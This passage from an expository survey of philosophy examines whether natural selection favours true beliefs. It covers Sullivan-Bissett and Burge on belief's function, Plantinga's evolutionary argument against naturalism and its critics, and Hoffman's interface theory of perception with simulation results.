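Both accounts also have trouble with a creature that has no history. Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing, by chance, an exact copy of him. This "Swampman" has no ancestors and no designer, yet the philosopher Ernest Sosa thought he could still have warranted beliefs soon after his creation. Boyce and Plantinga reply that such an accident may be impossible, and that if it is possible, Swampman might acquire a design plan by accident. They add that if he has no design plan, his true beliefs are true only by luck. An accidental design plan fits badly with the view that function needs a designer. The claim about luck is consistent with that view but hard to accept, since Swampman could find his way to Davidson's house as reliably as Davidson could.

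### Explaining transparency by function

Sullivan-Bissett uses biological function to explain transparency, which is the way people who ask whether to believe something end up asking whether it is true. She thinks a state is a belief because of its effect on action. A belief, by itself, disposes people to act in ways that would satisfy their desires if the belief were true. This definition doesn't require beliefs to aim at truth. But human beliefs come from mechanisms whose function is to produce true beliefs, and she holds that selection shaped people's brains so that they consider only the evidence when deliberating about what to believe.

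Sullivan-Bissett's example is a philosopher who has strong evidence that her partner is unfaithful but would rather not believe it until she has finished writing a paper. By Owens's reasoning, if truth were merely her goal, she could give it up for the sake of the paper. If a norm merely permitted her to believe truths, she could choose not to believe this one. She can't do either. On Sullivan-Bissett's account, this is because the philosopher's brain determines what she believes, and she has no choice in it.

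Sullivan-Bissett argues that the reason minds work in a certain way need not be a reason that people consider. So even if true beliefs spread because they were useful, people need not ask themselves whether a belief would be useful. Similarly, people probably like sugar because it supplied their ancestors with energy, but a child who wants a biscuit isn't thinking about energy.

A weakness of the explanation is that it relies on brain structures nobody has identified. In *Belief, Truth, and Biological Function*, Sullivan-Bissett (2014) also argues that belief-forming mechanisms have a second function, to produce beliefs that help the believer whether or not they are true. If so, it isn't obvious why people never openly consider usefulness when deciding what to believe. Perhaps such beliefs help only while people don't notice why they hold them. For example, a patient who expects to recover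 only because the thought cheers her up would probably find it less cheering if she knew that was why she believed it.

Sullivan-Bissett accepts that the mechanisms behind human beliefs have the function of producing true beliefs, but she denies that belief must by its nature be directed at truth. Creatures with a different history might have beliefs without transparency, and Swampman could have beliefs too. She also thinks biology explains only a weak sense in which true beliefs are correct and false ones incorrect. She considers any stronger norm an illusion, which she explains by the usefulness of believing in such a norm.

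### Burge's objection

The American philosopher Tyler Burge argued in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010) that accuracy and biological success are different kinds of success. When a hare runs from grass that only the wind has moved, it has represented the world wrongly, but selection may have favoured that caution. An animal that sees a distant star accurately may gain nothing by it. Biological function is a matter of practical success, so Burge thinks it can't be the source of the standard by which representations are accurate or inaccurate. He still believes that representing accurately is a natural function, but not one that reduces to any biological function.

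In *Burge on representation and biological function*, Vicente examines three of Burge's arguments and finds them unconvincing. One possible reason for doubt is that a biological function can be distinct from survival itself. A heart can pump perfectly in an animal that is starving to death, but pumping blood is still a biological function because it helps explain why animals with hearts survived. Accuracy could be a biological function for the same reason, even though it is different from practical success.

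Burge's point is more damaging where accuracy may not explain the success. The hare's ancestors may have survived because they ran whenever there was a fox, regardless of how often they ran when there wasn't one. If selection favoured only running when there was a fox, then producing true beliefs about foxes was never the mechanism's function. Philosophers can't settle whether selection worked this way by analysing the concept of function, because the answer depends on which variants the hare's ancestors competed with.

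Burge keeps the natural end's standard of truth but gives up the biological explanation of where it comes from. The standard applies whether or not truth is useful, to a mathematician's belief about infinite sets as much as to a hare's belief about a fox. It is the part of the natural end that is hardest to explain on the selected-effect account.

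## Plantinga's argument that naturalism undermines trust in reason

Charles Darwin was unsure whether we could trust the convictions of an evolved mind. In a letter of 1881, he mentioned his inward conviction that the universe was not the result of chance, but added that a "horrid doubt" always arose about such convictions, because the human mind had developed from the minds of lower animals. He asked whether anyone would "trust in the convictions of a monkey's mind". Many people who accept evolution think it gives them a reason to trust their minds, since creatures with badly mistaken beliefs would have died out.

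In 1987 the philosopher Patricia Churchland wrote that nervous systems enable animals to feed, flee, fight and reproduce. She thought a fancier way of representing the world is an advantage only if it suits an animal's way of life and helps it survive, and that "truth, whatever that is, definitely takes the hindmost."

In *Evolution versus Naturalism*, Plantinga turns these remarks into an argument that nobody who understands it can rationally accept both naturalism and evolution. He acknowledges that Darwin probably had religious and philosophical convictions in mind, not beliefs about everyday matters, such as whether the teapot is in the cupboard. Plantinga objects to combining evolution with the belief that nobody guided it, not to evolution itself, which he thinks God could have guided. If he is right, a naturalist has no reason to think that the mind is good at producing true beliefs,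 even if that is one of its biological functions.

In the argument, N is naturalism, E is the claim that human faculties evolved as current theory describes, and R is the claim that those faculties are reliable. P(R | N&E) is the probability that they are reliable if naturalism and evolution are both true.

1. P(R | N&E) is either low or "inscrutable", meaning that nobody can tell what it is.
2. If a person accepts N and E and sees that premise 1 is true, this gives her a defeater for R.
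3. Doubt about R then spreads to every belief her faculties produce, so she has a defeater for all her beliefs.
4. For someone who accepts N and E, those beliefs include N and E themselves.
5. So nobody who sees all this can rationally accept N and E together.

Plantinga adds that nothing can defeat this defeater, because the naturalist would have to use her own faculties to assess any evidence that they are reliable. Even if the argument succeeds, naturalism could still be true, because the conclusion is only about whether people can rationally believe it.

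### How beliefs might affect behaviour

Natural selection can improve a creature's beliefs only through what the creature does. To avoid favouring his own species, Plantinga imagines creatures much like humans on a planet much like Earth, and lists four ways in which their beliefs might be related to their behaviour:

- Beliefs have no effect on behaviour. Thomas Huxley, Darwin's great defender, compared consciousness to the steam whistle of a locomotive, which has no influence on the engine.
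- Beliefs affect behaviour, but their content (what they are beliefs about) makes no difference. In an example that Neels reports, someone reads a poem so loudly that a glass breaks, but the meaning of the poem has nothing to do with it.
- Beliefs affect behaviour through their content, but the creatures would be better off without them.
- Beliefs affect behaviour through their content, and they help the creatures to survive and reproduce.

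If the content of beliefs makes no difference to behaviour, selection can't favour true beliefs over false ones, because a belief's truth depends on its content. Plantinga thinks it very unlikely that beliefs are simply harmful, and sets that case aside. The common-sense view is that beliefs affect behaviour and are helpful. For example, a man who wants a beer and believes there is one in the fridge goes to the fridge.

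Plantinga argues that even in this case the beliefs might be mostly false, because behaviour depends on desires as well as beliefs. His example is Paul, a prehistoric hominid who meets a hungry tiger and needs to run. Paul might run because he wants to live and thinks the tiger will eat him. But other combinations of belief and desire would also get him away. He might want to be eaten, but think this tiger is unlikely to do it and run off to look for a better prospect. He might think the tiger is a cuddly pussycat and that the best way to pet it is to run away from it. Or he might take the tiger for the starting signal of a race he hopes to win.

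One lucky mistake would not make Paul's faculties unreliable, so Plantinga also describes errors that could affect nearly everything Paul believes. In one example, Paul thinks that every plant and animal is a witch. His belief that "this witch is about to eat me" is false if there are no witches, but it makes him run at the right moment.

### The weighted average

Exactly one of the four cases must hold, so the overall probability of reliable faculties is an average of the probabilities in each case, weighted by how likely the case is. If C₁ to C₄ stand for the four cases, then:

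P(R | N&E) = P(R | N&E&C₁) × P(C₁ | N&E) + P(R | N&E&C₂) × P(C₂ | N&E) + P(R | N&E&C₃) × P(C₃ | N&E) + P(R | N&E&C₄) × P(C₄ | N&E)

Plantinga calls an exact calculation "laughable", but he offers some rough figures. He gives the common-sense case a weight of 0.3 and a 0.9 chance of reliable faculties, and the cases where the content of beliefs has no effect a combined weight of 0.7 and a 0.2 chance. The overall chance of reliable faculties is then 0.27 + 0.14 = 0.41. The table compares this with one of his own variations and with two sets of invented figures.

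| Estimates | Weight of the common-sense case | Chance of reliable faculties in that case | Chance in the other cases | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plantinga | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.41 |
| Plantinga, with equal weights | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| Invented, optimistic | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.82 |
| Invented, pessimistic | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.20 |

Plantinga describes his result as less than one half and says that even significant changes to his figures would not change it much. But his own variation raises it above one half. Anyone confident that beliefs guide behaviour through their content, and that this usually makes those beliefs accurate, will get a high figure.

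Plantinga gives the common-sense case a low weight because he thinks nearly all naturalists are materialists, for whom a belief is a structure in the brain. The electrical signals that travel from this structure to the muscles seem to explain the movements without any role for the belief's content. *In Defense of Sensible Naturalism* (Draper 2007) replies that naturalism only denies that there are supernatural beings, so a naturalist can hold that beliefs are part of nature and affect behaviour through their content. Draper calls this view "sensible naturalism", and thinks that if it is true, evolution probably produced reliable faculties. But he sees no way to tell how likely sensible naturalism is given naturalism alone, so he concludes that P(R | N&E) is inscrutable rather than low.

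Neels points out that most people who consider the argument will heavily favour the common-sense case. In 1993 Plantinga put the chance of reliable faculties in that case at only somewhat more than one half. Neels replies that, for these people, even this figure leaves the overall probability above one half, which is hardly low enough to be a defeater. This isn't very reassuring, since few pilots would trust an altimeter with a 55 per cent chance of being reliable. A naturalist does better to dispute the figure for the common-sense case as well, as in the optimistic row.

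Neels also raises a newer objection about what kind of probability Plantinga can use. Plantinga prefers objective probabilities, which don't depend on anyone's opinion. But traditional theists, including Plantinga, usually hold that God exists necessarily. If so, the objective probability of naturalism is zero, and P(R | N&E) is undefined, because calculating it means dividing by P(N&E), which is also zero. Neels concludes that Plantinga must be talking about rational degrees of belief, and that naturalists can then use their own common-sense weights.

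Plantinga could insist that people give possibilities equal weight when they have no reason to prefer one, a rule known as the principle of indifference. But according to Neels, the same rule would forbid anyone without evidence to think God's existence more likely than not, and Plantinga has long argued that people can rationally believe in God without evidence. Neels suggests that Plantinga could avoid this difficulty by dropping the probabilities and claiming that if naturalism and evolution were true, human faculties would be unreliable. That is a much stronger claim, though, and Plantinga would need a new argument for it.

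### A thousand beliefs

Plantinga has another argument for a low probability, which doesn't depend on these weights. He developed it in response to the objection that materialists can identify a belief's content with physical properties of the brain, which would allow the content to affect behaviour. On this view, believing that a tiger is near just is having neurons arranged in a certain way.

Plantinga replies that a belief's truth would still make no difference to behavior, because the neurons would send the same signals to the muscles whether the belief was true or false. He concludes that a helpful belief has a probability of about 0.5 of being true. If a creature has 1,000 independent beliefs, the chance that at least three-quarters of them are true is less than 10⁻⁵⁸. For a single faculty that produces 100 beliefs, the chance is less than one in a million.

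The arithmetic is right. The chance is the same as getting at least 750 heads in 1,000 coin tosses. But beliefs are not independent like coin tosses, because a single faculty produces many of them. If a woman's eyesight is so poor that she misreads one distant road sign, she will probably misread the next one too.

Suppose instead that the thousand beliefs come from four faculties, with 250 from each, and that each faculty has an even chance of getting everything right or everything wrong. Any given belief still has a 0.5 probability of being true. But at least three-quarters of the beliefs will be true if three or more faculties get everything right, and the probability of that is 5/16, or about 31 per cent, which is still low but far higher than 10⁻⁵⁸.

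Plantinga (2007), in *Against "Sensible" Naturalism*, says that even if the beliefs were as dependent on each other as possible, the probability of reliable faculties could not exceed one half. This is correct if the beliefs are all true or all false together, but other kinds of dependence allow a slightly higher probability. Suppose a creature has a two-thirds chance of getting exactly three-quarters of its beliefs right and a one-third chance of getting them all wrong. The average probability that one of its beliefs is true is still 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2. Two-thirds is the highest figure possible. The tiny number therefore comes from assuming independence, and the real dispute is over whether each belief has only an even chance of being true.

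### Whether truth makes a difference

A belief can cause the same behaviour whether it is true or false, but that doesn't make it equally helpful in both cases. Boudry and Vlerick (2014), in *Natural Selection Does Care about Truth*, give the example of an early hominid who believes that a mushroom isn't poisonous. He will eat it whether or not he is right, but if he is wrong it may kill him.

Plantinga rejects the suggestion that a belief helped a creature's ancestors because it was true, arguing that the physical properties of the brain explain the helpful behaviour. But the two explanations are compatible. A key's shape explains how it turns, but explaining why it opened a particular door also requires mentioning the lock.

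Fitelson and Sober (1998), in *Plantinga's Probability Arguments Against Evolutionary Naturalism*, make a similar point about probability. They accept that once a set of beliefs B is known to produce helpful behaviour, its truth gives it no further advantage:

P(B evolves | B is helpful and true) = P(B evolves | B is helpful and false)

It doesn't follow that truth is irrelevant to whether B evolves:

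P(B evolves | B is true) = P(B evolves | B is false)

They use a barometer as a comparison. Someone who already knows a storm is approaching learns nothing more about the chance of rain from a low reading, but someone who doesn't know about the storm should take the reading as a sign of rain.

Plantinga's deeper challenge is that nothing in naturalism connects the content of a belief with the creature's surroundings. In his reply to Draper, he imagines the first worm to have a belief. Some neural structure makes the worm move in a useful way and also happens to give it a belief, but that belief could be about anything. He compares it to a dream of climbing a rock face in Yosemite, where the brain activity behind the dream may be useful even though the dreamer is in bed.

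Draper argued that a creature sharing its bath with an alligator would be more likely to survive if its beliefs about the bath were true. Plantinga replies that the creature might believe it was sitting under a tree eating mangoes and still leap out, as long as its nerves and muscles responded properly to the alligator. It needs what he calls "indicators", neural structures that vary with the surroundings. The human body has indicators for blood pressure and temperature, although people usually have no beliefs about either.

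The best reply is that what a belief is about depends partly on what it makes a creature do. Boudry and Vlerick quote the British philosopher Stephen Law, who asks what a state means if, together with a strong desire for water, it typically sends someone five miles south. It very likely means that there is water five miles south, not five miles north. By this standard, a state that makes a creature flee alligators, avoid rivers containing them and warn its young about them is not a belief about mangoes. Boudry and Vlerick complain that Plantinga treats content like the labels on a calculator's keys, which anyone can swap without changing the number each key enters.

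Plantinga objects that a naturalist who expects the laws of nature to match useful behaviour with true beliefs assumes that human faculties are reliable, which is the point at issue. The objection may be fair against someone who takes the match for granted. But Law's claim is about what it is for a state to have content, and it applies even to creatures whose beliefs are mostly false. Law's reply, like Papineau's theory of content, is weaker for beliefs that rarely guide action.

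### Whether Paul's mind could have evolved

Linking content to behaviour doesn't rule out Paul's strange combinations, since a false belief and an odd desire can produce the same movements as a true belief and a normal desire. In the 2009 draft *Plantinga's Belief-Cum-Desire Argument Refuted*, Law argues that this works for a single false belief but not for a faculty that keeps producing new ones.

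One of Law's examples is a hominid who concludes the opposite of what his experience supports. He sees that others live if they eat and die if they don't, and he concludes that eating will kill him. If evolution has also given him a desire to die, he will eat. But he also sees that those who hunt get food and those who stay at home get none, and he concludes that hunting will leave him without food. Since he wants food in order to die, he stays at home and starves. His desire to die offsets the first mistake but makes the second fatal, and evolution couldn't have supplied desires in advance to suit every conclusion he might draw.

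Law finds it just as hard to imagine faulty perception that would help someone survive. If Paul saw every tiger as a rabbit, an instinct to flee from rabbits would save him. But if he saw a tiger as a rabbit one day and a chair the next, no fixed set of desires could help. Even consistent errors become hard to compensate for when several hominids have to cooperate, for instance when one distracts a snake while another crawls along a ledge to reach food.

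Fitelson and Sober add that selection can act only on variants that actually appear. Zebras run from lions instead of shooting them with machine guns because no zebra ever had a machine gun, not because running works better. Similarly, Plantinga would have to show that minds full of useful errors were available among human ancestors, not just describe such minds.

Boudry and Vlerick make a related objection, which they call "adaptive path dependency". They argue that once a species relies on beliefs to guide its actions, it needs those beliefs to be roughly right about the things that matter to its survival. Plantinga observes that many organisms, such as bacteria, get by without any beliefs. But this doesn't show that a species that relies on beliefs could do without them, just as the fact that most animals get by without wings doesn't show that a swallow could.

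The witch believers are harder to exclude, because their error never affects what they do. Draper answers that anyone who believes "this witch is a dangerous alligator" also believes, at least implicitly, that this is dangerous, that it is an alligator and that it is an animal. So these people have one false belief alongside many true ones. Draper thinks Plantinga's examples tend to start with a mind that tracks the truth and then add an error. If that is the easiest way to build a useful but mistaken mind, evolution would probably have produced the accurate mind without the error.

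Plantinga is right that survival doesn't guarantee true beliefs, but he goes too far in saying that it doesn't "even suggest" that human faculties are reliable. If Draper found an alligator in his bath, he could survive by believing it was a beautiful but dangerous mermaid. He would probably not survive most other false beliefs, such as that the bath was empty, that it held a rubber duck or that the alligator was gentle. Survival is therefore evidence that beliefs about things like alligators are accurate.

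### From a low probability to a defeater

Even if P(R | N&E) is low or inscrutable, it isn't obvious that a naturalist has a defeater. Merricks (2002), in *Conditional Probability and Defeat*, imagines being dealt a particular poker hand. The hand was very improbable given almost anything else he knows, but he can see the cards, and the improbability gives him no reason to doubt his eyes. Fitelson and Sober suggest that many people who know that birds fly and accept special relativity have no idea how probable special relativity is given that birds fly. This is no reason for them to give up special relativity.

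Plantinga agrees that a low conditional probability is not always a defeater. He thinks it is one here because a faculty's origin is clearly relevant to how far anyone should trust it, and he supports this with analogies. In one, an explorer on a distant planet finds a radio-like device that produces English sentences about matters she can't check, such as whether Caesar had eggs on toast before he crossed the Rubicon. She believes the sentences at first, but then realises she has no idea who made the device or what it is for. Plantinga thinks she should then stop believing them.

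Draper and Merricks both object that people's trust in their own minds is unlike the explorer's trust in the device. The explorer never had a good reason to trust it, whereas Plantinga himself holds that people start out with a rational trust in their faculties. Merricks offers a better comparison, in which he has used a telephone for years without trouble and then learns that almost all telephones made by the same company are unreliable, and the natural conclusion is that he was lucky.

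However, Merricks can check his telephone by, for instance, asking his friends whether they heard him. Nobody can check all her faculties without using any of them. Plantinga's best analogy, from Internet Infidels' *Naturalism vs. Evolution* (2007), involves a drug called XXX that may destroy the reliability of a person's mind. Suppose a woman learns that she took some at a party, and that it ruins nine minds out of ten. She would be rash to conclude that she was lucky just because her thoughts seem clear, since they might seem equally clear if the drug had worked. So Merricks's objection seems weak if the probability really is low. Draper accepts that a low probability would be a defeater, but denies that it is low.

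Draper's argument that an inscrutable probability is harmless is stronger. He points out that P(R | E), the probability of reliable faculties given evolution alone, is inscrutable too. This doesn't trouble theists who accept evolution, because they have other beliefs that bear on whether their faculties are reliable, and naturalists can give the same reply.

The view that inscrutability is a defeater also has an odd consequence. Plantinga (2000), in *An Evolutionary Argument Against Naturalism*, says that David Hume had a defeater for all his beliefs because he thought nobody could know how the world and its inhabitants came about. The same would be true of a medieval farmer who once wondered where human minds came from, and whether such an origin would make them reliable, and gave up. It is hard to believe that he could then no longer rationally hold any of his beliefs, such as the belief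 that he had feet.

Fitelson and Sober also question whether a defeater for R would defeat every other belief. Someone who has reason to doubt that 90 per cent of her beliefs are true may have no reason to doubt that half of them are. She wouldn't rely on a source that was right only half the time, but if some of her faculties are more reliable than others, she might lose confidence in her views about the origin of the universe and remain confident that it is raining.

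(Plantinga used to have a second argument, which was meant to show that naturalism and evolution are probably not both true. Fitelson and Sober found that its probabilities were inconsistent, at least if naturalism and theism were about equally likely and were the only serious options. Plantinga (2003), in *Probability and defeaters*, admitted that the argument contained an error but maintained that his main argument was unaffected.)

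### A narrower argument

Some defenders of the argument now apply it only to beliefs about the ultimate nature of reality. Blondé (2023), in *EVAAN*, claims only that metaphysical beliefs are unreliable if naturalism and evolution are true. Since naturalism is a metaphysical belief, it would still defeat itself. Neels illustrates why such beliefs might be unreliable with the example of a person running from a tiger, who does not need to know whether the tiger is wholly present at each moment or spread out through time, with only a slice of it present now.

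This version avoids most of the objections about tigers and alligators. But a naturalist can reply that she accepts naturalism because of the success of science, and that she has no special faculty for metaphysics. Draper argues that people use the same mental abilities in science as in everyday life. Boudry and Vlerick add that scientists don't depend on the unaided mind. They can use telescopes, mathematics and their colleagues' criticism to improve on the rough beliefs they started with. The theory of evolution itself conflicts with the natural assumption that species never change, which suggests that people can reason their way out of beliefs that come easily to them.

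Plantinga would say that telescopes are no help to someone whose faculties are thoroughly unreliable. That is true, but anyone making the narrower argument grants that her everyday faculties are fairly good. How far science supports naturalism remains uncertain, since scientists can describe how species evolved without settling whether God guided the process.

### Whether theism does better

Plantinga thinks theists escape the problem. According to Christian teaching, God made human beings in his own image, and Plantinga takes this to include the capacity for knowledge. God would therefore have arranged the laws of nature so that the brain states that produce people's beliefs usually produce true ones. This is close to Aquinas's view that God made the intellect with truth as its natural end.

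The claim that God exists doesn't by itself imply that human faculties are reliable. Licon argues in *But Theists Do It Too* that theists believe much about God's intentions is unknown to them. For all they know, God wants people to have unreliable faculties for the sake of some good they can't understand. If theists can't rule this out, the probability that their faculties are reliable is inscrutable, and by Plantinga's own standard they have a defeater for all their beliefs, including their belief in God.

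Plantinga can answer that Christians believe specifically in a God who wants people to have knowledge. But he is then adding an assumption that makes reliable faculties likely, as Draper did for naturalism by adding that beliefs guide behaviour through their content. It would be unfair to compare theism with such an assumption to naturalism without one. Fitelson and Sober note that theists can formulate their view so that it makes any observation as probable as they like. They ask why theists who appeal to God to explain reliable minds don't also appeal to him whenever a scientific theory makes an outcome merely probable.

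The pattern of human error is a further difficulty. Fitelson and Sober cite psychologists who think people make systematic mistakes in reasoning. They argue that evolution could easily have made people good at practical matters and worse at philosophy, theology and theoretical science. A theist has to explain why a perfectly good and powerful God would have made minds like that.

Christians can explain reason's failures by the doctrine that the Fall wounded it, but this makes Plantinga's comparison between theism and naturalism harder to sustain. If sin damaged reason mainly in moral and religious matters, as Aquinas and Plantinga both suggest, Christians can still trust their eyes and memories, but the damage is worst in the area that includes their belief in God. A Christian may reply that God repairs the damage through faith, but she would then be using one religious belief to defend the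 others, and Plantinga's argument does not allow a naturalist to defend her beliefs with science in the same way.

Stacey and McNabb (2024), in *Sola Scriptura and the Evolutionary Argument Against Naturalism*, use an argument like Plantinga's against some Protestants. They argue that people who accept *sola scriptura*, the doctrine that the Bible alone is the final authority, can't reasonably hold that the Catholic and Eastern churches are in doctrinal error. Someone who thinks that most Christians badly misread the Bible for centuries has to ask why his own reading should be more reliable.

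Boudry and Vlerick think the argument counts against theism more than against naturalism. Plantinga himself mentions religion as an example of beliefs that naturalists consider both false and useful. If evolution can produce such beliefs, belief in God may be one of them. Theists can answer that God might have used evolution to make people believe in him. But they have to weigh the evidence for these two explanations with the same evolved minds as everyone else.

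## When natural selection favours accurate representation

Plantinga's Paul escapes the tiger because his strange desires happen to suit his strange beliefs. Selection could also favour false beliefs in a more ordinary way, by making creatures overcautious. Suppose a creature hears 100 rustles in the grass, and tigers cause two of them. Running away always works, but the energy and feeding time lost reduce the creature's fitness by 1 unit. Staying put reduces it by 99 units if there is a tiger and by nothing if there isn't. A creature that always runs loses 100 units, and one that never runs loses 2 × 99 = 198.

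If the creature runs every time because it believes there is a tiger, it does well even though it is wrong 98 times out of 100. Psychologists call this pattern error management. When one kind of mistake does far more harm than another, selection should favour creatures that lean towards the less harmful one. Stich had a creature like this in mind when he denied that selection guarantees true beliefs.

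But cautious action does not require false belief, because a creature with an accurate idea of the odds would run too. It gives each rustle a 2 per cent chance of being a tiger, so it would lose an average of 0.02 × 99 = 1.98 units by staying put, compared with 1 unit by running. It should run whenever the probability of a tiger is above 1/99, or about 1 per cent. It therefore runs from all 100 rustles and loses the same 100 units.

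The accurate creature even has an advantage if the same belief guides more than one decision. Suppose that at each rustle the creature must also decide whether to carry its young to another den. It loses 20 if it moves them, and 99 if it leaves them and there is a tiger. The accurate creature leaves them, since the expected loss from doing so is only 1.98, and loses 198 over the 100 rustles. The creature that is sure of a tiger every time moves them every time and loses 2,000.

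However, estimating probabilities takes a more complex brain. If an animal only ever responds to a rustle by running, a crude alarm would serve it just as well and take fewer resources to maintain. It is then unclear whether the animal has a false belief, because a state that makes it run when there is a 2 per cent chance of a tiger might mean "tiger", which is usually false, or "possible tiger", which is always true.

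### Whether any false belief helps in itself

In 2009, Ryan McKay and Daniel Dennett asked whether evolution has produced any false beliefs that are adaptive in themselves. The belief in the tiger is a poor candidate, because an accurate belief and a cautious policy would bring the same benefit.

A comment on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2019) mentions two other candidates. The philosopher Christopher Peacocke imagined a prey animal that survives because it sees a predator 30 feet away as only 20 feet away. An animal that saw the distance correctly and fled at 30 feet would do equally well, and it would also know how far to jump to cross a stream. Adrienne Prettyman described real cases in which systematic inaccuracies in human spatial vision help people tell things apart. Similarly, a street map that enlarges the city centre gets distances wrong but lets people read the street names.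 These inaccuracies are useful because they give people more accurate knowledge of something else.

False beliefs might also help people to cooperate. In the simulations of *Evolving useful delusions* (2014), agents that misperceived the payoffs of a game came to cooperate with their neighbours. An agent that began to see the payoffs correctly could exploit the others and do better, at least for a while, so the delusion was useful mainly because the neighbours shared it. But agents that saw the payoffs correctly and cared about each other would also have cooperated, so the simulations don't show that cooperation requires false beliefs.

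Plantinga's hopeful patient is a stronger candidate. If hope itself helps her body recover, she couldn't get the same benefit by acting on the accurate estimate of one in ten, because the benefit doesn't come through her decisions. Whether hope does this is a medical question. Even if it does, the argument covers only beliefs that help a person simply by being held, and a belief about where the river is helps her only when she acts on it.

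### Perception as an interface

The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman and his colleagues make the much more sweeping claim that humans have evolved to perceive almost nothing of the real world. Most vision scientists disagree. *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness*, a paper from Hoffman's group, quotes the psychologist Stephen Palmer's view that vision "is useful only if it is reasonably accurate".

Hoffman compares perception to a computer desktop. Two files in the same folder on the screen may be far apart on the hard drive, and showing their true locations would only get in the way. Hoffman and two colleagues (Mark et al., 2010) added that an interface needs much less information than a faithful picture, which saves time and energy. On this "interface theory of perception", even space, time and physical objects may belong to the interface rather than to reality.

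In *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (2022), Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues explain the reasoning with a frog whose eggs hatch only in moderately salty water. Suppose the frog can tell apart only four kinds of pool. If its perception followed the actual salt level, fresh water and very salty water would look different, although both kill the eggs. If its perception followed the chance of hatching, both would look equally bad, and the frog could use its few categories to pick out the best pools. A frog that uses pools only for laying eggs would do better with the second kind of perception.

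The example works because more salt is better only up to a point. If hatching always improved with salt, a frog that perceived how good a pool was would also perceive how salty it was. Hoffman's group argues that payoffs with a peak in the middle are common, since an animal can die from too little water or too much. In their simulations, creatures that perceived payoffs drove those that perceived quantities to extinction.

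The Psychonomic Society's *Is Interface Theory a Special Case of Q-morphs or Full-blown Solipsism?* argues that one of these contests was unfair because the simulated accurate organism's categories were so badly placed that it couldn't distinguish between the levels that mattered most. Shifting them slightly would probably have made it much more successful. The psychologist Barton Anderson raised a deeper problem in 2015, which is that an animal that perceives only how good its salt level is can tell that something is wrong, but not whether it needs more salt or less. The more common it is for payoffs to peak at an intermediate level like this, the more often an animal will need to know which side of the peak it is on.

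### The "Fitness Beats Truth" theorem

Prakash, Stephens and colleagues, in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, tried to prove the point in general. In their model, a creature receives sensations and has to choose between the things that caused them. Each sensation *x* could come from several states of the world, and each state *w* has a payoff *f*(*w*). The creature knows the payoffs, how common each state is and how likely each state is to produce each sensation. From these it can work out P(*w* | *x*), the probability of each state given the sensation. The theorem compares two ways of choosing:

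- The "truth" strategy finds the single likeliest state behind each sensation, and picks the option whose likeliest state has the highest payoff.
- The "fitness-only" strategy works out the average payoff of each sensation, F(*x*) = Σ *f*(*w*) P(*w* | *x*), and picks the highest.

A strategy takes over a very large population if it earns at least as much as its rival against both kinds of opponent, and more against at least one. Prakash and colleagues conclude that, over all possible payoffs and prior probabilities, the chance that the fitness-only strategy meets this condition is at least (*n* − 3)/(*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of sensations the creature can have. This minimum is 0.5 for five sensations, 0.8 for 11 and 0.98 for 101.

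Almost by definition, no strategy can have a higher average payoff than the fitness-only strategy, which picks the option with the highest one. The fraction is an estimate of how often the two strategies will prefer different options, and it rests on the assumption that every pairing of their preferred options is equally likely. That might be reasonable if payoffs were completely arbitrary. But when a creature has sharp senses and similar things have similar payoffs, the most likely state will usually be a good guide to the average payoff, and the two strategies will mostly agree.

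The truth strategy and the fitness-only strategy can lead to different choices. Suppose a hungry animal has to choose between two bushes. Bush Y has a certain payoff of 5. Bush X has a 0.4 chance of belonging to a species with a payoff of 10, and a 0.2 chance of belonging to each of three species with no payoff. The most likely species is the good one, so an animal using the truth strategy treats X as worth 10 and picks it, even though its expected payoff is only 0.4 × 10 = 4. An animal using the fitness-only strategy compares 4 with 5 and picks Y.

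The "truth" strategy loses because it discards the probabilities and acts only on its best guess, not because it is too accurate. The animal that picks X believes that X is the good species, and a belief like that is false 60 per cent of the time. A third animal that believed exactly what the evidence supports, that X has a 40 per cent chance of being good, would represent the world more accurately and would choose Y. The fitness-only strategy uses all the probabilities, so in this model it draws on more information about the world than the truth strategy does.

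Prakash and colleagues defined truth as choosing the likeliest state because this gives the best chance of being exactly right and is, in their view, a standard way to model vision. They could also reply that selection could do the averaging in advance. An animal might be born with a fairly strong liking for the look of X and a stronger one for the look of Y, without representing any species. They doubt that perception estimates states of the objective world, and they describe both strategies in those terms only to compare them.

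For one fixed choice, this reply seems right. But inborn preferences will fail if the animal wants the bush for shelter instead of food, or if a blight makes the good species poisonous. The animal then needs new averages, which it can't work out without the probabilities of the different species. Prakash and colleagues argue that changing payoffs don't affect the theorem, because both strategies face the same payoffs at any moment. Their argument holds for a creature that recalculates every time, but such a creature has to keep track of what is in the world as well as what is good for it.

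### One way of seeing, many goals

Hoffman's frog uses perception for only one task. In 2012 Hoffman and Manish Singh considered whether perception would become more accurate if it served several purposes. They saw "no principled reason" why it should, but left the question open for future modelling. Ten years later, Berke and colleagues modelled it using the same kind of simulation as Hoffman's group.

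The simulated world contains 11 resources in a fixed order, like 11 levels of salt. Each agent sees every resource as either red or green. Its perception counts as accurate, or "veridical", if all the reds are on one side of a dividing line and all the greens are on the other. For example, six reds followed by five greens is accurate, but three reds, five greens and three more reds is not. In each round an agent sees between two and 11 of the resources and knows which task it faces. It takes a resource of the colour with the higher average payoff for that task. After 100 rounds the agents reproduce in proportion to their total payoffs, and each colour has a small chance of flipping in their offspring. The first agents have randomly assigned colours, and about 99 per cent of such assignments are inaccurate.

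Berke and colleagues ran this simulation 1,000 times for each number of tasks, with 1,500 generations in each run. With one task, accurate perception came to dominate in only 8 per cent of runs, much as Hoffman would predict, and in those runs the best resources usually happened to be at one end of the scale. Accurate perception came to dominate in 12 per cent of runs with five tasks, more than half with 200, and 97 per cent with 2,000.

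Many of the two thousand tasks were nearly the same, because the researchers drew them at random. When the researchers chose just two tasks and varied how much their payoffs overlapped, accurate perception dominated in 10 per cent of runs if the payoffs were almost identical, 91 per cent if they overlapped by about half, and 100 per cent if they hardly overlapped. An animal that lays eggs in salty pools and feeds in fresh ones might already face enough variety for selection to favour accurate perception.

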